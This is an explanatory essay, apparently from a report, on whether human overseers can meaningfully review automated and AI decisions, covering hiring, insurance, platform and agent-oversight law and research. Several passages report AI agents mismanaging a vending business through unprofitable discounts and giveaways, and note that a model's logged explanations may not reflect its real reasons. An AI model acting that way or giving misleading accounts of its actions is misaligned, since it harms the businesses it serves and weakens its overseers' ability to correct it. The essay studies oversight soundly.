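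California's definition is the most useful for judging an individual reviewer. If a human reviewer meets all three of its conditions, the technology falls outside the state's rules on automated technology used for significant decisions, including hiring and lending. Otherwise, the business must notify people beforehand, explain its use of the technology on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses that use the technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

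A manager who thinks that "41 per cent fit" is the probability of succeeding in the job fails the knowledge condition. One who understands the number but never looks at anything else fails the second condition. But a manager could meet all three conditions and still miss most bad transcripts, because someone who knows how to interpret a score may not recognise a wrong one. The definition also gives businesses a reason to exaggerate their reviewers' role, since doing so spares them from having to provide notices and opt-outs.

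The UK Act is vaguer. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement, and requires whoever assesses this to consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The UK regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, gives more detail. Reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and they should weigh it up, look at all the available data and consider other factors.

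A token review also has milder legal consequences in Britain than under the EU's version of Article 22. The Act allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention. It keeps stricter limits mainly for sensitive data such as health records. A British retailer whose manager adds nothing may therefore be acting lawfully if it tells applicants about the automated decision and lets them contest the result. Whoever reviews a contested result needs to be competent, just as the first reviewer did.

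EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. It covers companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. It requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, in almost the same words as the AI Act. It goes further by protecting them from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, which would have helped the Polish advisers. Platforms must also have enough staff for effective oversight.

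The directive requires "a human being" to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, but that provision doesn't repeat the competence requirement. Workers can ask for a review and must get a reply within two weeks. They also have access to a contact person, who must have the necessary competence, training and authority. If these rules had applied when Uber closed the four accounts in the Amsterdam case, the drivers would have had someone to question, though not necessarily the people who made the decisions.

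### American health insurers

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off on denials for the mismatches in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

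Cigna disputes this account. It describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool that speeds up payments, not as AI. It also says that nobody loses care because the reviews happen after treatment. A patient could still have to pay the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that their policies promised a doctor's judgement but that doctors signed off on claims in batches. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the patients' claims and let others proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would break the law. The ruling therefore didn't establish how long any doctor spent on a claim or whether the doctors were competent.

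A case against UnitedHealth in Minnesota concerns a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used it to override doctors and that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge let the claims for breach of contract continue and dismissed most of the others.

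Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it covers only denials that were appealed, and the plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be far lower than 90%, though it could also be high enough to show that the reviewers were useless.

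California responded to such reports with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. The law bars insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer gains little by arguing that its program isn't AI.

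SB 1120 is unusual in naming the subject a reviewer must understand. An insurer would struggle to defend having a dermatologist rule on spinal surgery, although it could argue from the law's grammar that "competent" applies only to the other professionals and that any licensed physician qualifies. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't have considered the patient's history, but the law sets no minimum time. It also doesn't require the doctor to know anything about the software's errors, so a spinal surgeon could satisfy it and still accept a prediction based on the wrong patient's scan.

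It also leaves out many Californians, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves.

### What a court can learn from one decision

Courts and regulators can establish afterwards that a reviewer lacked the time or authority to review a decision, or had no reasons for it. A login record may show that the decision took two seconds. Written instructions or a former employee may confirm that reviewers were told never to change a score. A company that can't produce a single explanation from its reviewers is in the position Uber was in.

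A sincere reviewer who can't recognise errors is much harder to detect. Suppose the hiring manager watches every video, may overrule any score and writes a paragraph about each applicant, but catches only six of every 20 bad transcripts. An applicant who sues will receive a file showing that the manager watched the whole video and gave reasons for the decision. Those reasons may sound better than a more able manager's, because this manager honestly looked for faults that would explain the score of 41.

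The applicant might prove that the transcript was garbled and the manager missed it, but one error is weak evidence of the manager's ability. A manager who catches 90% of 200 wrong scores still leaves 20 people with a justified complaint, and one of those complaints can look exactly like a complaint about a manager who catches 30%. The court sees the case only because the manager got it wrong, so to judge the manager's ability it would need results from many other applicants, whom the claimant usually can't identify.

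Many people never complain. Nearly two in five Dutch residents don't know they have a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them, according to research by the Dutch regulator that PPC Land cites.

Regulators have begun to recommend better evidence. The Dutch draft suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether reviewers object. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, includes error detection rates, injected anomalies and regular tests of how people decide without the system. It also recommends an up-to-date list of the skills each role requires. A regulator that asked for these results could distinguish the manager who catches 90% of errors from the one who catches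 30%.

The EDPS describes its checklist as a self-assessment tool, not a formal test of compliance, so an institution that leaves every box empty hasn't necessarily broken the law. Companies also have a reason not to test their reviewers. If the retailer found that its manager caught six errors out of 20 and kept the manager in the job, that result would probably be the best evidence a rejected applicant could obtain. Regulators could reduce this problem by treating a poor result more leniently when the company acts on it, and by counting it against a company if it cites human review as a defence but has never tested its reviewers.

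## What can be done when no one available can evaluate the system

If a hiring manager catches only 6 of 20 bad transcripts, the employer has to find out why before choosing a remedy. An overseer may be unable to evaluate a system for any of four reasons, and training mainly helps with a lack of expertise.

| Why the overseer can't judge | Example | What training can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden information | The software firm won't explain how its scores are calculated | Little, though it can teach people to probe the system from outside |
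| Too little time | A manager has one afternoon for 300 videos | Little, since even a skilled reviewer has to watch them |
| Too little expertise | A manager doesn't know that bad audio lowers scores | A lot, though skill in the task itself can take years |
| Output beyond any available expert | Nobody can tell which of two research plans will succeed | Nothing, until somebody knows what to teach |

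An employer may be tempted to treat all four as a lack of expertise, because a training course costs less than extra reviewers. Ben Green, a Ford School professor who surveyed government policies on human oversight, told the Financial Times in February 2025 that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025).

General-purpose AI may worsen the shortage of time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that an officer can oversee a narrow tool such as a risk score by adding context the tool lacks, without redoing its calculation. But a language model that analyses a case file does the officer's job. To find its mistakes, the officer has to work out the correct analysis, so the AI saves no time.

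That argument doesn't hold for some mistakes. If a summary of a 60-page file places a suspect in Leeds on 3 May, an officer can check the relevant page in a minute. But if the summary leaves out a threat mentioned on page 48, the officer will find the threat only by reading the file.

### Outputs that experts struggle to judge

Some of the best current evidence on this problem comes from research, where experts have to judge ideas before anyone knows the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had ten AI safety researchers score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Its test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best-performing AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the confident researcher's preferred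 proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These figures measure agreement with reference choices, each of which is one researcher's opinion. Nobody carried out the projects to see which was more useful, so the 77% figure doesn't mean that experts are wrong 23% of the time. Given that figure, though, a regulator couldn't sensibly require overseers of such work to match an expert's choices 90% of the time, because other experts probably wouldn't manage it even on pairs chosen for being clear.

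Lack of time may also explain some of the disagreement. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion, and that the AI also worked with few resources and no web search.

In theoretical physics, AI can already do better than the experts who mark it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

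An overseer who trusted those solutions would have rejected correct answers. However, the experts could judge these answers, since they could recognise their own mistakes once they had a reason and the time to look again. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, the comparison would not have revealed it.

The benchmark also graded only final answers to well-defined questions, so it doesn't show whether anyone could follow Astra's reasoning. Chandra and colleagues add that AI agents still need human experts to choose worthwhile questions, though they base this on experience rather than measurement.

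Wrong answer keys are a wider problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited 98 physics questions that a model had apparently failed in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of difficult questions written by experts. It attributed 86 of the failures to errors in the benchmark, four to the grading and only eight to the model. Anyone who tests overseers on material this hard should have the answer key checked first, or they may mark correct answers wrong.

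### Why AI agents strain Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. This is hard with AI agents, which carry out long tasks by taking many actions on their own. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the article assumes an overseer can understand the system's behaviour as it happens and can stop or reverse it.

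Suppose an agent answers 40 emails an hour, or 320 in an eight-hour day. A person who spent two minutes checking each one would need almost 11 hours. Several agents would soon produce more than a whole team could check. An employer could make the agent wait for approval, but would then lose most of the benefit of using it.

Checking actions one at a time may also miss a problem. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Any one discount could be ordinary salesmanship, and only someone who looked at the month's accounts would see that the business was losing money.

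A stop button helps only if someone knows when to press it. Designers of an automatic kill switch must specify its triggers in advance, which is difficult when an agent meets new situations. Reversing an action requires a safe state to return to, so an employer can restore a deleted draft but not undo the effect of sending rejections to 300 applicants.

Gardhouse and colleagues also conclude that deployers don't have to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. That seems too pessimistic, since deployers must follow the instructions for use, which include those measures. They are more convincing in arguing that the Act may not entitle a firm that builds an agent on another company's model to enough information about that model. Recruitment software carries the same risk.

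### Setting the rules before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose moving much of the human judgement to before and after the agent's work. Their example is an agent that handles the correspondence of a research group's leader:

1. Before the agent starts, the leader writes down its goals, limits and values, and the conditions under which it must ask. It might decline routine invitations, keep unpublished results confidential and refer every journalist to her.
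2. The agent then works without approval for each message, but hands over when one of those conditions applies.
3. Afterwards she inspects its records and its reasons for what it did, and revises the rules.

Baum and colleagues consider setting rules for the agent in advance arguably compatible with Article 14, because giving the agent its instructions is part of using it. The draft European standard also counts retrospective review as an oversight measure. But Article 14 still requires that someone can intervene during use, so advance rules alone aren't enough.

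The leader no longer has to judge 320 emails a day, but she has to foresee what could go wrong and write rules the agent will interpret as she intended. This is harder than briefing a human assistant, who learns what matters from colleagues and can explain it back to her. An agent has no such background, so she has to spell out things she has never needed to put into words.

Baum and colleagues identify four points at which this can fail: the rules may be incomplete, the agent's version of them may differ from hers, the agent may break them, or she may miss the problem when she inspects its work. The policing paper gives a reason to worry about inspection in particular. A language model generates its explanations in the same way as its other output, so a plausible reason in the log may not be the real one. She should therefore check what the agent did before she reads its explanation.

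Inspection also comes too late when an action can't be undone. A sensible precaution is to make the agent ask permission before certain kinds of action, such as paying money, deleting records or writing to someone outside the organisation. Actions like these are much easier to define than an "unusual situation".

### Outcomes, samples and narrower uses

Organisations have other ways to manage without judging every output, but each still requires somebody to be competent at something.

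An organization that has no one able to evaluate a system's reasoning can judge its outcomes instead. A retailer that can't follow how its software scores applicants could check whether people with high scores become better shop managers. Somebody has to choose the right measure of success, wait for the results and allow for missing ones, since the retailer won't see how the people it turned away would have done.

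Mathematics offers an unusually clear case of this method, because a computer can check a formal proof that no person could easily follow. In September 2026, OpenAI released such a proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but that is much less work than checking the proof.

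Sampling lets a few experts study some cases thoroughly. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 customer complaints a month, and a specialist spends an hour on each of 100 chosen at random. If the agent mishandles 3% of complaints, the specialist has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mishandled complaint. If the agent does something disastrous in one complaint per 1,000, the chance of finding a disaster is only about 10%. Sampling therefore helps find common faults but does little to prevent rare disasters. The specialist must be able to judge the hardest cases, and should review whole complaints because each step may look reasonable by itself.

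Narrowing a system's permitted use can make it possible for someone available to evaluate it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* recommends that police forces prefer a narrow tool whenever one is viable and record their reasons when it isn't. A general-purpose model behind a simple screen can still fail in unexpected ways, so it doesn't count as a narrow tool. Banks similarly limit how they use models they haven't finished validating.

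Someone also has to notice when the system's use widens. In one of the policing paper's examples, a summary of an incident report seems a minor convenience until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The person who enforces the limit therefore needs to understand the organisation and know who reads the summaries, more than they need to know how the model works.

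### Pooling specialists

Several specialists together may be able to judge a system that one specialist cannot. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) gives six principles for designing oversight on the assumption that individual overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. One of the six is that decisions be made collectively.

The results from TASTE suggest that convening a panel of experts isn't enough. On proposals that answered the same question, researchers' initial preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement was 49%. It reached 68% only when Baig and colleagues restricted the count to preferences that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion, which made up less than a fifth of the comparisons. A panel therefore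 needs people who can tell when they don't know, and an organisation that will accept "we can't judge this" as an answer.

Few organisations could assemble such a panel for every system they buy. The policing paper proposes one independent body that would develop tests, publish its methods and decide which general-purpose systems police forces may use. Scarce experts could then help every force, and their jobs wouldn't depend on a supplier or a police chief. But the body's errors would also affect every force, so outsiders need enough detail to check its work.

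### Help from another AI

A reviewer can also use a second AI to look for mistakes. This is one approach to scalable oversight, which the UK's AI Security Institute describes as the problem of correctly rewarding intended behaviour that people can't efficiently judge. Laux noted that the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act didn't specify whether AI could assist overseers, and Article 14 as adopted doesn't settle the question either.

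The physics results show how much a second AI might help a reviewer check Astra's answers. When the models could search the web, Astra solved every problem that any other model solved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 problems and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34. If a reviewer had used them to check Astra's answers, Opus would have failed to confirm three correct ones and Gemini 15. Neither could have supplied the right answer to the one problem Astra missed, though a different wrong answer might have raised doubts. A weaker AI can thus give the reviewer more work, and the reviewer still needs the expertise to settle each disagreement.

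AI is less reliable at judging ideas. Fable 5 scored 60% on TASTE at its highest effort setting and 48% at its lowest. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, although they had only 18 pairs of this kind.

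Other tests had similar results. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. According to a summary of the paper, current models are persistently too optimistic about the proposals. *rTaste* (2026) found that research agents were worse at judging their own proposals than at producing good ones, which is a reason not to let an agent review its own work.

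A reviewer who uses an AI assistant therefore has to know its biases. One easy precaution is to ask for each comparison twice, with the options in the opposite order the second time, and ignore the answer if it changes. AI assistance is probably most useful when it points to something a person can verify. In the physics study, an automated analysis of the answers found two questions that didn't fully specify their conventions, and the researchers could confirm this by reading the questions.

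Having a second AI manage the first doesn't remove the need for a person. Anthropic repeated its vending machine experiment with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the Wall Street Journal.

### Deciding not to deploy

If none of these methods works, an organisation can decline to use the system. The policing paper calls for a pause on operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed tests for particular police tasks and learned how the systems behave in them, because a system is much harder to withdraw once staff depend on it and managers have promised savings. The AI Act's duty to suspend risky use applies only once a system is in use, when withdrawing it may already be hard.

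Even the decision to pause requires competence. Someone has to recognise that nobody can evaluate the system, and have enough authority to refuse a product that colleagues want. They also have to compare the system with the existing process. If overworked officers now read only half of the reports they receive, an imperfect AI might still be an improvement. A pause is easiest to justify where the existing process works tolerably well and the AI's mistakes could do serious harm.

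### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green argues that rules on human oversight can make the public less safe. The 41 policies in Green's survey assume that people can do the oversight expected of them, although there is little evidence that they can. An agency can then adopt a flawed system, point to the human reviewer as the safeguard, and avoid fixing the flaws.

In the benefits example, an agency might accept software that wrongly flags residents of homeless shelters on the grounds that an officer reviews each flag. Without the officer, the agency would have to defend the software's error rate. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term "humanwashing" for vague claims about a "human in the loop" that make a system look better than it is. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes having a human in the loop as quickly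 becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

Green proposes putting the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify that use and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

The agency would then have to test its officers on flags with known errors before launch, which most rules on overseers don't require. But agencies could produce weak evidence, so whoever reviews it would have to understand error rates. The requirement would also be expensive for minor systems, so it makes most sense for decisions such as stopping someone's benefits.

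### Who gets the blame

Overseers who can't evaluate a system may still take the blame for its failures. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

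The operators made the accident worse, as Elish accepts, but managers had ignored a recurring fault in the plant's filters, and designers had left essential information out of the control room. More training might have made the operators more suspicious of the reading they had, but it couldn't have supplied the missing one. An inquiry into an overseer's mistake should therefore first establish what that person could see and how long they had, and then ask whether they were competent.

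As a partial answer for agents, Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets an agent's rules should have to answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. This moves responsibility away from whoever is watching when something goes wrong. But an employer could still create a new scapegoat by making a junior employee write the rules and refusing to let that employee restrict the agent.

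### What a person can still do

Human overseers can still be useful. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Much of the discouraging evidence concerns the two higher levels, which are detecting errors and achieving better results together than either the person or the AI would alone.

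People can often catch obvious errors without understanding the system. An AI agent running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An office assistant with no training in AI could have refused both if the agent had needed approval first.

A person can also hear objections. A claimant whose benefits have stopped can give an officer information the system never had, such as that 30 people share an address because it is a homeless shelter. The officer needs the time to confirm this and the power to restore the payments, but doesn't need to know how the software works.

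Stopping a system can require less expertise than evaluating it. A retailer could decide in advance to halt its interview-scoring software if five applicants in a week report garbled transcripts. The person counting the complaints would not need to know how to judge an interview, although whoever set the threshold would need to consider how many complaints are normal.

These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they don't justify using a system that is often wrong in ways the person can't see. Suppose the benefits software makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and only ten of them are absurd. An officer who catches those ten leaves 490, and appeals may correct some of them. The agency should have to justify using the software given the mistakes that remain, and should tell the officer in writing which errors it expects them to catch.
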